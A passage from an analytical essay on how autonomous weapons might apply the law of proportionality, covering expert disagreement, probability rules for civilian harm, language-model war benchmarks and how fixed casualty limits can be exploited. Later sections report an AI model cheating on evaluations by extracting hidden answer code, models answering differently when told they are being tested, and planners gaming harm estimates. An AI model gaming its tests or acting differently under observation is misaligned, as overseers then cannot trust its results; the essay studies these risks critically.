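The American officers tolerated more civilian casualties than the Israeli ones, so the nationality of the officers who supply the answers would affect the limit a model learns. The article also quotes a co-author, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, on the coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of deaths: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". The researchers had hoped experts would help them find it.

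In an earlier experiment on targeted killings, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon found that 331 lawyers and legal academics also changed their judgments of proportionality when relevant facts changed. A model could therefore learn from experts which facts matter and in which direction. It is much less likely to learn a common limit, because the experts don't have one. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the 2020 experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all.

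A panel could discuss each case before answering. Zurek and colleagues propose that human annotators score possible outcomes, and mention a system for online democratic deliberation as a model for collecting the scores. Discussion can correct misunderstandings and bring out facts some members missed. If the members still disagree, the panel can vote or take an average, but the result is then the panel's decision rather than a discovery about what "excessive" means. This can be an advantage over an average taken from old strike files, because a named panel can publish its reasons and people can hold it to account.

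### Learning only the clear cases

Designers could also train the model to answer only where people agree and to refer everything else to a human, rather than average their judgments. In the example of the two commanders, it would approve strikes with up to two deaths, refuse those with eleven or more, and refer those with three to ten. Somebody would still have to decide how much agreement is enough. If the designers required unanimity, a single panel member who rejected every strike expected to kill civilians would cause the model to refer any such strike that another member approved.

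Referral needs a working radio link and a person with time to answer. A weapon that can't reach anyone would have to hold fire in all eight disputed cases, exactly as it would with a preset limit of two. The strict commander could have named that number directly, so learning would add little. A learned model could be more useful to the staff who set the limits. If they proposed a limit of eight deaths for a supply truck, a model trained on many officers' answers could predict that most officers would refuse, and the staff would have to defend their figure before launch.

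### Matching an algorithm to a particular person

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tested a different approach, which keeps each person's judgment separate. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, In the Moment, it noted that two experienced leaders may decide differently in the same situation and that there is often no single right answer. The experiments concern medical triage (deciding whom to treat first), not targeting. DARPA (2023) described the first phase as covering small military units in austere conditions.

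Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the decision-making software that the contractor built for the programme. Evaluators first score a person on an attribute, such as how strongly a medic favours patients from their own unit. A language model then rates how strongly each option reflects that attribute, and the software uses simple arithmetic to select the option whose rating is closest to the person's score. If a medic scores 0.7, and treating a comrade first rates 0.9 while treating a stranger first rates 0.2, the software chooses to treat the comrade first because 0.9 is closer to 0.7.

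*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 military medical staff. The team measured four attributes: favouring patients who were less to blame for the situation, favouring one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more patients instead of staying with the current ones. Each participant then saw decisions made by three kinds of software: one matched to them, an unmatched baseline and one deliberately mismatched. When they had to choose which to delegate to, they preferred the matched software to the baseline 85% of the time. They also trusted software more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

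These results show that software can imitate individual differences well enough for people to notice and prefer it, but not that the preferred decisions were right. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so software that faithfully copied a medic's preference for their own unit could break the law. *ALIGN (2025)*, a paper on a similar system, gives an example with a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries, and the baseline software treats him first. When set to high "moral desert", the system treats the other person first because they have more moral merit.

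For an earlier triage dataset, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers (2024)* used written prompts to make a model show more or less of an attribute. One prompt told the model it could break a rule if following it would give a worse result. An army that used this method for targeting could change how much weight the machine gives to civilian harm by rewriting a sentence of its prompt, without collecting new decisions from commanders.

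The closest-match method has another fault if applied to targeting. Suppose a commander's tolerance of civilian harm measures 0.5, and two possible attacks bring the same advantage but rate 0.5 and 0.1 for harm. The software would choose the more harmful attack because it matches the commander's tolerance better. Tolerance is the most harm a commander will accept, not the amount the commander wants, so the software would have to minimise harm first and use the tolerance only as a ceiling.

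According to Kitware, the programme's second phase began in April 2025, extended the work to cybersecurity and aims at delegation with no human in the loop.

### The weightings in language models

General-purpose language models also produce judgments about force, although nobody trained them on records of commanders' decisions. Armed forces are interested in them as planning tools. Drinkall listed US contracts for systems that use these models to suggest courses of action, and tested three models' choices in a simulated air war.

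In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and ports, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike an expected death toll, averaged from three historical attacks, which ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. Each model ran 30 simulations, split equally between scenarios in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East:

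| Model | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Simulations with at least one such strike | Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The death tolls in the last two columns, which cover only dual-use and civilian targets, rose during the simulations for all three models. No dual-use target had a toll above 30, so LLaMA-3.1 must have attacked civilian targets to reach its late average of 37.4. The region made much less difference than the model, and Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

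However, the benchmark doesn't measure how models weigh harm against advantage. It gives the targets no military value, and it doesn't count civilian deaths from strikes on military targets, where the proportionality rule most often applies. Deliberately attacking a hospital full of patients is unlawful whatever the advantage. Drinkall also warns that the models may have been encouraged toward aggression because 15 of the 30 available actions were strikes, and that the death tolls are useful only for comparing models.

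A later benchmark, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests legal judgment more directly. It gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Compliance with legal constraints ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The small models often failed to identify a hospital as protected, while the strongest ones mostly made subtler errors, including misjudging proportionality when several aims competed.

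The small models matter most for weapons, because a weapon that can't rely on a radio link has to carry its own computer. Engineers often shrink models further by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. A weighting that passed its tests in a data centre could therefore change when engineers fit the model into a weapon.

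The scores depend on a prior judgment about what is excessive. Three military law experts wrote checklists that compare advantage with harm, and three language models applied them by majority vote. Other experts might have judged excessiveness differently, given the disagreement De Wijze and colleagues found. The three scoring models were also among the nine models under test, so each voted on its own answers.

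In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) inferred models' weightings from their answers, though for the decision to start a war and not for single strikes. He asked 20 models to rate their willingness to go to war from 0 to 100. The scenarios combined high or low values of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. This full coverage let Chupilkin separate the effect of each factor, which is impossible with a file of approved strikes.

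He then repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and the effect of civilian victims relative to that of the chance of success rose from 0.71 to 1.11. Most of the rise came from a weaker response to the chance of success, and the models may not have given civilian victims any more weight than before. Since the factors were only "high" or "low", the answers can't be used to work out how many deaths a model would accept.

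As with a weapon's learned weighting, nobody wrote down the trade-off behind a language model's advice, so people can find it only by testing the model on many cases. But the advice comes from general text and the developer's own training, so its weighting may be one that no commander has ever held. The advice is also less stable, because it can change with the wording of the request, while a single fitted w gives the same answer to the same numbers. Chupilkin's result means an army can't assume that a model will apply the same weighting on a mission as in an announced test.

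The person who receives the advice can reject it or ask for alternatives, but no one can do this once a weapon has acted on its own weighting. This difference shrinks if staff approve nearly every recommendation, because the model's weighting then determines most strikes, as it would in a weapon.

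## How should the machine decide when it does not know how many civilians are present?

Preset limits, scores and learned weightings all need a figure for the civilian harm a strike would cause. The examples so far have supplied one, such as two deaths at the fuel depot. A real weapon has sensor readings, maps and intelligence of varying age, from which it can at best estimate a probability for each possible death toll. The software then needs a rule for turning those probabilities into a decision.

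### From the sensor to the death toll

The weapon first has to detect people. A thermal camera can pick out a family in a courtyard but can't see through a concrete roof, so a count of zero may mean nobody is there or everybody is indoors. The software must then classify the people it detects. If it detects 90% of the civilians present and correctly classifies 90% of those, it will count about 81 in every 100. A programmer can correct for this by dividing the count by 0.81, but that leaves a count of zero unchanged. For a building where the sensor detects nobody, the software needs other information, such as how often buildings of that kind are occupied at that hour.

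Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, give the example of a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. If the software wrongly classifies this person as a fighter, it removes a civilian from the expected harm and adds a fighter to the military advantage. They multiply the chance that the target has been misidentified by the chance that the strike will kill, so chances of 10% and 80% give an 8% chance of killing a civilian by mistake. They would accept more doubt about identity when the target is more valuable, whereas the certainty threshold in Arkin's governor does not vary with the target's importance. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but Schmitt and Schauss point out that states have always attacked some targets despite doubt.

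People may also enter or leave the danger area after a bomb is released. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 metres in the 30 seconds before impact.

The weapon's effect depends on the building. Schmitt and Schauss note that wooden buildings collapse more easily than concrete ones, and that people on the top floors or near the exterior walls may be more likely to die. Their formula for total harm multiplies the value of each person or object at risk by the probability of harm, then adds the results. Suppose two people in a wooden annexe each have an 80% chance of dying, and three people in the concrete main building each have a 20% chance. Counting each life as one, the expected number of deaths is 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.2.

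Indirect harm, such as deaths after a power cut, is the least certain. According to Schmitt and Schauss, the US Department of Defense's manual leaves "remote" harm out of the assessment because it is so hard to predict. They would instead include foreseeable indirect harm, as would the ICRC. In software, leaving indirect harm out has the same effect as forecasting that none will occur.

Small individual risks can add up to a large total. Suppose a strike cuts the power to 50,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying as a result. The expected number of deaths is five, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is over 99%. Software that checked each person separately and discarded improbable deaths would report no harm.

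### When 90% does not mean 90%

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Of 1,000 buildings that the software labels "90% likely to be empty", about 900 should be empty. To check this, testers need to know who was inside.

Software that is well calibrated in one place may be poorly calibrated in another. Suppose half the buildings in a test area are occupied, and the sensor detects no sign of life at 90% of the empty buildings and 10% of the occupied ones. Out of every 100 buildings, it will detect no sign of life at 45 empty ones and five occupied ones. The software is therefore correct when it assigns a 90% probability of being empty to a building where the sensor detects no sign of life.

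The army then uses the weapon in a crowded city where 80% of buildings are occupied. In every 100 buildings, the sensor shows no sign of life at 18 empty ones and eight occupied ones, so only 69% of the buildings that appear empty really are. If thick insulation hides people from the sensor, so that it misses 30% of occupied buildings instead of 10%, the figure falls to 43%. The software still reports 90%, because it has no data showing that the city is different.

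The ICRC expects users to know whether the time of day, the weather or enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe two other sources of error that are common in machine learning. A model may be "overfitted", meaning it has learned quirks of its training data, and it may perform badly when engineers transfer it to a new task or setting. They would therefore judge a risk by its severity, its likelihood and the quality of the information used to estimate that likelihood.

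The same estimate can be much less certain when it rests on less data. If inspectors found one of ten buildings occupied, their best estimate of the occupancy rate would be 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from below 1% to about 45%. If they found 1,000 of 10,000 occupied, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run only from 9.4% to 10.6%. Software that stores only the 10% figure can't distinguish these cases. A more cautious program would use the upper end of the interval, and would not attack in surroundings unlike any in its test data.

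### Three rules for one building

Suppose an enemy is storing weapons in a building, and a commander has judged that destroying them would justify up to five civilian deaths. There is a 90% chance that nobody is in the building and a 10% chance that 40 civilians are. A strike would kill everyone inside.

The most-likely-value rule uses the most probable death toll and ignores the rest. The expected-value rule multiplies each possible toll by its probability and adds the results. With a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 40, this gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 = 4. The chance-limit rule caps the probability of exceeding the commander's limit, here at 5%.

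| Rule | What it treats as the expected harm | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | The single most probable death toll | 0 deaths | Pass |
| Expected value | The average over all possible tolls | 4 deaths | Pass |
| Chance limit | Any toll with too large a chance of occurring | 10% chance of more than 5 deaths | Fail |

The most-likely-value rule is the hardest to defend because a machine using it would forecast zero deaths even if the building had a 49% chance of holding 400 people.

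The expected-value rule accounts for both the size of a possible disaster and its probability. Its answer of four deaths is an average over many such strikes, since any single strike will kill either nobody or 40 people. The strike passes only narrowly, because the expected toll exceeds five once the chance of occupancy rises above 12.5%. In the crowded city, where the real chance was 31%, the expected toll would be about 12, and with the insulation it would be about 23.

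The chance-limit rule blocks a strike with a substantial risk of disaster even if the average toll is low, but it doesn't account for how large the disaster might be. A 4% chance of killing 40 people and a 4% chance of killing 4,000 both pass a 5% limit. The expected-value rule would block the second strike, because its average toll is 160. Designers can therefore require a strike to pass both tests. They would still have to choose the 5% limit, which is a judgment about acceptable risk to civilians and can't be derived from sensor data.

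Schmitt and Schauss also discount the military advantage by the chance of achieving it. In their example, killing a commander may achieve little if the enemy quickly finds a good replacement. Most preset limits don't account for the chance that the strike will fail. If five deaths are acceptable when the strike is certain to destroy the stored weapons, a 60% chance of success reduces the limit to three by the same reasoning. The strike on the building then fails the expected-value test as well.

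Before attacking, the weapon could check the building with a second sensor. Suppose this sensor detects people in 80% of occupied buildings and gives a false alarm at 5% of empty ones. Of 1,000 buildings like this one, 100 are occupied, and the second sensor misses 20 of them. The other 900 are empty, and it gives no alarm at 855. If it gives no alarm, the chance that the building is occupied is 20 in 875, or 2.3%, and the strike passes all three tests. The duty to take precautions requires this second check where it is feasible. But if the roof that blocked the first sensor also blocks the second, the check provides no new information, and the chance of occupancy is still 10%.

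### Which rule does the law use?

The treaty bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm but does not specify how probable the harm must be. The drafters chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of". Schmitt and Schauss think the chosen words appear to require more certainty, although the official who reported on the negotiations could not explain the difference.

Later groups of experts have disagreed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, says that harm need not be certain but that a mere possibility is not enough. Most of its experts thought that harm an attacker reasonably expects should count in full and speculative harm should not count at all. A minority thought that less probable harm needs less military advantage to justify it. Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority, whose view is close to the expected-value rule. The Harvard manual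 on air and missile warfare counts harm that is "more likely than not". The British military manual forbids an attack on a fuel depot if the attack creates a "foreseeable risk" of excessive loss, which is closest to the chance-limit rule but gives no percentage.

These readings give very different figures for the building. Under the Harvard test the expected harm is zero, because 40 deaths are unlikely, and under the Tallinn minority's approach it is four. Under the majority's approach it is 40 if a 10% chance is enough for a reasonable expectation, and zero if that chance is only speculation. A programmer who followed the majority would have to choose the probability at which the expected harm jumps from zero to 40.

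The Harvard test can disagree with the most-likely-value rule. Suppose a strike has a 40% chance of killing nobody, a 30% chance of killing 10 people and a 30% chance of killing 20. The most likely toll is zero, but the strike is more likely than not to kill at least 10.

Schmitt and Schauss make a good case against any probability cut-off. Counting unlikely harm in full would block too many attacks, and leaving it out would ignore a real danger to civilians. However, they warn that nobody can measure the values in their formula precisely, and they intend it as a way of thinking, not as arithmetic. A commander can use it that way, but software that applies the formula has to put numbers into it and multiply them.

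### A hundred strikes

Suppose an army uses the expected-value rule to attack 100 such buildings, each occupied or empty independently of the others. Each strike passes the rule with an expected toll of four. The chance that at least one building is occupied is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. On average, ten buildings will be occupied and 400 people will die. The actual number of occupied buildings will probably be between five and 16, with between 200 and 640 deaths.

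The most-likely-value rule performs even worse over the whole campaign. Its forecast for each strike is zero, so the forecasts add up to zero, although the most likely total is 400.

Limiting the probability of a mass killing in each strike does not prevent this either. If every building had a 5% chance of being occupied, each strike would pass a 5% limit, but the chance of at least one mass killing in 100 strikes would be 99.4%. Keeping that chance at 5% across the whole campaign would require a limit of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for each strike. Few forecasts of whether people are at home could be that reliable.

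The law normally assesses each attack separately, so many attacks that each carry a small risk may all be lawful. But someone who launches 100 weapons with the same program can foresee the total risk, whereas a commander who approves one strike at a time may never add up the risks. The ICRC holds that users must ensure that every strike a weapon might make, over its whole area and period of operation, will comply with the law, but it does not specify how probable compliance must be. Its proposed limits on the number of strikes, the duration and the area would reduce the total risk, and its proposal to use these weapons only where no civilians are present would remove most of it.

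### Errors that all the weapons share

The calculation for 100 strikes assumed independent errors, but copies of the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that the intelligence behind every forecast is wrong and all 100 buildings are occupied, and a 90% chance that all are empty. Each strike has the same probabilities as before, and the expected total is still 400 deaths. But the campaign now has a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing 4,000 people.

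| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 400 | 400 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance of 4,000 deaths | Practically zero | 10% |

Real errors usually fall between these extremes, for example when software fails to detect people under one type of roof. Even a weak correlation has a large effect. If the correlation between any two buildings is 0.1, the number of occupied buildings typically strays from its average of ten by about ten instead of three, as measured by the standard deviation.

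Shared errors also make a good record less reassuring. If errors were independent and each strike had a 10% risk of killing a civilian, the chance of 50 strikes without a civilian death would be only about 0.5%, so such a record would be strong evidence that the risk was lower. But if the strikes shared one error, the same record could mean that the weapons had not yet reached a district where roofs hide people.

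Human crews also share intelligence, training and prejudices, so their errors aren't independent. But one pilot may notice washing on a line that another misses, whereas if a program doesn't recognise it, every copy will miss it. Blanchard and colleagues note that a malfunction can set off a chain reaction of unintended attacks.

The army could attack one building first and inspect the result, so that it can learn from any mistake before attacking the rest. In the extreme case, this would reduce the worst outcome from 4,000 deaths to 40, provided that the inspection can detect the deaths. Using different sensors and separately developed software would also help if they fail in different conditions.

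### How often do strikes miss civilians?

A forecast can be wrong even after a long period of watching the target. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military personnel had followed an aid worker's car for hours and misclassified him as a man preparing a bomb attack. The Israeli strike that killed two women in November 2023 had a different problem, because it relied on information that was seven hours old. These two cases do not show how often such mistakes happen.

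To measure that, investigators would need to visit the sites of a random sample of strikes that were expected to harm nobody and record who died. A sample of only the strikes that led to complaints would give too high a rate. One drawn from the attacker's own records would probably give too low a rate, because a camera that missed people before the strike may miss their bodies under the rubble. If investigators visited 300 randomly chosen sites and found no civilian deaths, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, but 1% is still 20 times the limit of one in 2,000 needed for the campaign of 100 strikes. The result would also apply only to the kind of war and terrain in the sample.

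Lists of deadly attacks can't provide this rate. For the death tolls in his simulated air war, Drinkall searched a database of conflict events from 2015 to 2024. To represent the upper range of possible harm, he chose the three deadliest attacks he could clearly match to each type of target. For hospitals the tolls were 60, 100 and 471, an average of 210. The figures don't show how many attacks on such targets killed fewer people or nobody, so a weapon could not use 210 as its forecast for a typical strike. One attack also raises the average to more than twice the middle value, which shows how much an expected toll can depend on rare disasters.

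### Doubt about the facts and doubt about what is excessive

All the uncertainty so far concerns facts, such as whether the building is empty, that people could check with better sensors, more time or someone on the ground. Even when the death toll is known, sensors cannot show whether it is excessive.

The two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse in software, which may represent both as percentages. Suppose half the officers on a panel consider a strike that kills six people excessive. A program could record this as a "50% probability of excess" and multiply it by a 10% chance that people are present, to get a 5% risk of an unlawful attack. But the 50% describes disagreement between officers, not how often the attack would be unlawful, and looking at the building again could change only the 10%.

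Zając sets out two opposing positions on doubt about what is excessive. Adil Haque holds that soldiers should attack only if the attack is clearly proportionate, because harming civilians is wrong without a decisive reason to believe it justified. Zając also quotes the lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who says the word "excessive" implies that the matter is not in doubt. On that reading, the law forbids only clearly excessive attacks.

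These positions give a machine opposite defaults. The attack on the ammunition train was proportionate under some reasonable weightings and disproportionate under others. Under Haque's standard, the weapon must not attack, but if the law forbids only clearly excessive harm, it may.

The Harvard manual, supported by Schmitt and Schauss, requires a "significant imbalance" between harm and advantage for an attack to count as excessive. This standard raises the amount of harm needed but does not set how sure the attacker must be that the harm will reach that threshold. A machine would still need a default for attacks close to that threshold.

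Part of the legal argument for attacking in cases of doubt comes from criminal law. As Zając explains, courts presume that a defendant is innocent, so a commander whose attack was not clearly excessive should not be convicted. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* similarly suggests that the drafters of the Rome Statute added "clearly" deliberately, to set a higher threshold for the war crime. But the presumption of innocence protects defendants at trial, so it does not give programmers a reason to make a weapon fire when they are unsure whether the attack is right.

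In *Indeterminacy in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Haque also makes a legal argument for caution. He believes the law of war aims to protect people as far as practically possible, and finds that it repeatedly provides "general protections with limited exceptions". That would support reading the permission to harm civilians narrowly. Schmitt and Schauss hold the more traditional view that the law balances humanity against military necessity, which gives less reason to resolve every doubt in favour of civilians. This dispute is unresolved, but designers can still choose the stricter default, because the law does not require anyone to attack.

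Haque's standard is the better default for targets such as depots and parked vehicles, because the army can often attack later if the weapon wrongly holds its fire, but it can't reverse a civilian's death. Zając believes his own proposals would meet this standard in the situations he describes. Holding fire does more harm when waiting endangers the attacker's own soldiers. Reasonable people disagree about the strike by Solis's captain, which put two lives at stake on each side. A machine with Haque's default would therefore hold its fire, and the wounded men might die unless a human took over the decision.

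## How can fixed limits be exploited by software, users and enemies?

An estimate of civilian harm can be wrong because a sensor missed somebody or because somebody distorted it for their own benefit. A weapon with a preset limit of five deaths attacks if its estimate is five but not if it is six, so anyone who can move the estimate between five and six can decide whether the weapon attacks.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if a government judges hospitals by how long patients wait in the emergency department, a hospital can improve its figure by keeping patients outside in ambulances, where their wait isn't counted. Computer scientists call it "specification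 gaming" when a program meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose.

A limit on civilian deaths is meant to restrict actual deaths, but the software can only compare the limit with an estimate. Planning software, the weapon's users and the enemy can all widen the gap between estimated and actual deaths.

### A planner that selects underestimates

Suppose a planner picks the attack with the greatest military advantage among those with an estimate of five deaths or fewer. It has three attacks to choose from:

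| Attack | Military advantage | Estimated deaths | Deaths a perfect forecast would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel store | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Workshop | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Garage | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The estimates are unbiased, since one is correct, one is three too high and one is three too low. But the planner rejects the workshop, which is actually within the limit, and attacks the garage, which is over it.

The more options a planner considers, the more likely it is to find one that passes a fixed limit only because its harm was underestimated. Suppose the limit is five deaths, every possible attack on a target would kill eight people, and the estimates vary around eight with a standard deviation of two. Each estimate then has about a 7% chance of being five or less. If the errors are independent, a planner that considers 20 combinations of weapon, angle and time has a 75% chance of finding at least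 one that passes. With 100 combinations, it almost always finds one. Real errors are correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still grow as the search became more thorough. The search in Arkin's governor is also affected because it keeps the release position with the lowest estimated damage.

Zając argues that estimation software removes one source of bias because it has no desire for a strike to go ahead, though he doesn't claim that such weapons would be free of bias in general. He is right about the estimator on its own, but a planner that searches for the most advantageous attack within the limit will favour attacks whose harm the estimator has underestimated. A planner trained by trial and error in a simulator may also learn to approach from directions where the camera sees fewer people, because that lowers the estimate as effectively as sparing them does.

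A second estimate of civilian harm, from different sensors and separately written software, would help if the weapon used it only to check the attack already chosen. If the planner used both estimates during its search, it would favour attacks whose harm both had underestimated.

### One attack divided into three

Suppose an enemy headquarters occupies three buildings, and destroying all three would kill 12 civilians. Under a limit of five deaths per attack, the software must reject this plan. But if it treats each building as a separate attack with four expected deaths, all three attacks pass and the same 12 people die.

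Relabelling the strikes does not change what the attacker must legally weigh. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Zając quotes, requires coordinated strikes in different places to be judged together. The ICRC adds that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so an army can't treat an entire war as one attack.

A ratio test resists this kind of splitting better than a cap does. If destroying the headquarters has an advantage of 15, the ratio of harm to advantage is 12 / 15 = 0.8, which fails a limit of 0.5. If each building accounts for a third of the advantage, each strike has a ratio of 4 / 5, which is also 0.8. The strikes pass only if the software credits each one with the whole advantage of 15, which lowers each ratio to 4 / 15, or about 0.27. A programmer can prevent this by making the software count harm and advantage over the same set of strikes.

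Combining unrelated strikes can defeat a ratio test. A strike with an advantage of 1 that kills four people has a ratio of 4 and fails on its own. If it is combined with a strike that has an advantage of 10 and kills one person, the ratio falls to 5 / 11, or 0.45, and both pass. The ICRC's position rules this out, since unrelated strikes must each be justified by their own advantage. The software therefore needs a record of which strikes belong together, and someone other than the planner should decide which ones do.

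### Agents that exploit their tests

A planner can select underestimates without any strategy for doing so, but more capable AI agents sometimes find ways around the test itself. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The evaluation used software tasks unrelated to weapons, and METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

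The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

An army that tested a planning agent could face the same difficulty, because a record of low estimated casualties might mean either that the agent had planned carefully or that it had found weaknesses in the estimator. METR also warns that if later models show much less of this behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

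The finding is less relevant to a program like Arkin's governor, which checks a fixed list of weapons and positions and can't rewrite its own tests. It matters more if armies use general-purpose agents to plan attacks. METR thinks prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it measured can't be applied to a military system.

### Adjusting the estimate until the strike passes

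People can also look for an estimate that keeps a strike within the limit. Suppose the limit is five civilian deaths, 20 civilians live in a building, and a strike would kill everyone at home. If staff assume that 30% are at home, the estimate is six deaths and the strike exceeds the limit. If they assume 25%, the estimate is five and the strike passes. Both assumptions may be reasonable, so an officer who chooses the lower one need not be lying. But the officer might not have questioned the 30% figure if the strike had passed with it.

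Zając expects software to be free of a pilot's temptation to do this, though he offers no data on how often pilots give in to it. Even if he is right, an autonomous weapon removes the bias only from the final comparison, because staff still choose the occupancy assumptions, map data and target category before launch. Zając notes that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of the moves they prefer, and that they value their own troops' lives above those of civilians, especially enemy civilians. If such biases affect the estimate, the machine would still approve the strike, even though it compares the estimate with the limit impartially.

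The machine can help inspectors by logging every estimate, including those that staff discarded. Inspectors can then see how many times staff ran the calculation and whether the estimates cluster just below the limit. A cluster doesn't prove manipulation, because planners may have switched to a smaller bomb to get below the limit, which the law is meant to encourage. Manipulation is more likely if the log shows that only the assumed occupancy changed.

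Users may also treat the limit as an entitlement. A limit of five is meant to rule out strikes expected to kill six people, but staff at a busy headquarters may come to read it as permission to kill five. Suppose they carry out 50 strikes a month with an average of one expected death each. If they stop looking for less harmful options because anything up to five passes, the average might rise to four. Expected deaths would then rise from 50 to 200 a month, even though no strike exceeded the limit. Michael Schmitt has raised a similar concern that officers in Gaza might read a daily limit as a quota. The duty to minimise harm still applies below the limit, so staff who reject the least harmful option should have to explain why, even when the strike they choose is well below the limit.

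### Changing one line of code

Someone with access to the software can change the limit. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed how small such a change can be. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot had this information and could walk to either button, point to either one, or do nothing. About once a second, it predicted the result of each action, scored the results and chose the action with the highest score.

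The preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), gives the three scoring rules, where q<sub>h</sub> is how good the outcome is for the human and q<sub>e</sub> how good it is for the robot:

| Version | Score | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q<sub>h</sub> | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q<sub>e</sub> | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human chose |
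| Aggressive | −q<sub>h</sub> | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

Only one line of code differed between the versions. A system that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm them, and a minus sign is enough to switch it between helping and harming.

Changing one number would do more damage in a weapon that scores attacks than in one that caps civilian harm. If the weapon scores attacks as M − w × H, changing the sign of w makes it choose whichever of two equally useful attacks harms more civilians. Raising a cap from five to 500 removes nearly all restraint, but it doesn't make the weapon favor attacks that harm more civilians. This is another reason to prefer a cap to a score.

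Vanderelst and Winfield see risks from unscrupulous manufacturers, user-adjustable settings and, most seriously, hackers. They argue that robots with explicit ethical rules are uniquely vulnerable because a few lines of code control so much of their behaviour. They have serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into robots where safety is critical. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they had full access to their own code and did not test how hard it would be for an outsider to gain access. A weapon without coded limits is no safer, because it already lacks the restraint that a hacker would remove.

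They suggest giving users no ethics settings to adjust, but a preset limit has to be adjustable, because commanders must lower it when the target becomes less important. They also suggest that a robot should confirm its rules with a secure server. In the 2018 paper, a robot that fails this check carries on without its ethical rules. In the preprint it shuts down, which is the only acceptable response for a weapon.

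### One more civilian near the target

An enemy can exploit a fixed limit without access to the code. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Winfield notes that people can "game" an ethical robot by tricking it into misbehaving. Exploiting a known limit is even simpler, because the enemy can make the weapon hold its fire by giving it correct information.

Suppose the enemy values a depot at 6 units and each of its civilians' lives at 1, and an attack would kill everyone nearby. The table shows the enemy's average result against a weapon with a fixed limit of five, and against an attacker who strikes three times out of four when civilians are present and always when they are not:

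| Civilians near the depot | Fixed limit of five | Attacker who strikes three times out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −6 |
| Five | −11 | −8.25 |
| Six | 0 | −9 |

Against the fixed limit, the enemy does best by keeping six civilians near the depot, because the sixth protects both the depot and the other five. Against the less predictable attacker, it does better to keep civilians away, but only if it values their lives. An enemy that gives their lives no weight would still use six civilians, because they reduce its average loss from 6 to 4.5. Unpredictability is therefore least effective at deterring the enemies most willing to use human shields.

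An enemy may be able to work out the limit by watching which targets the weapon attacks. For example, it might see that the weapon destroys depots with five people nearby and leaves those with six.

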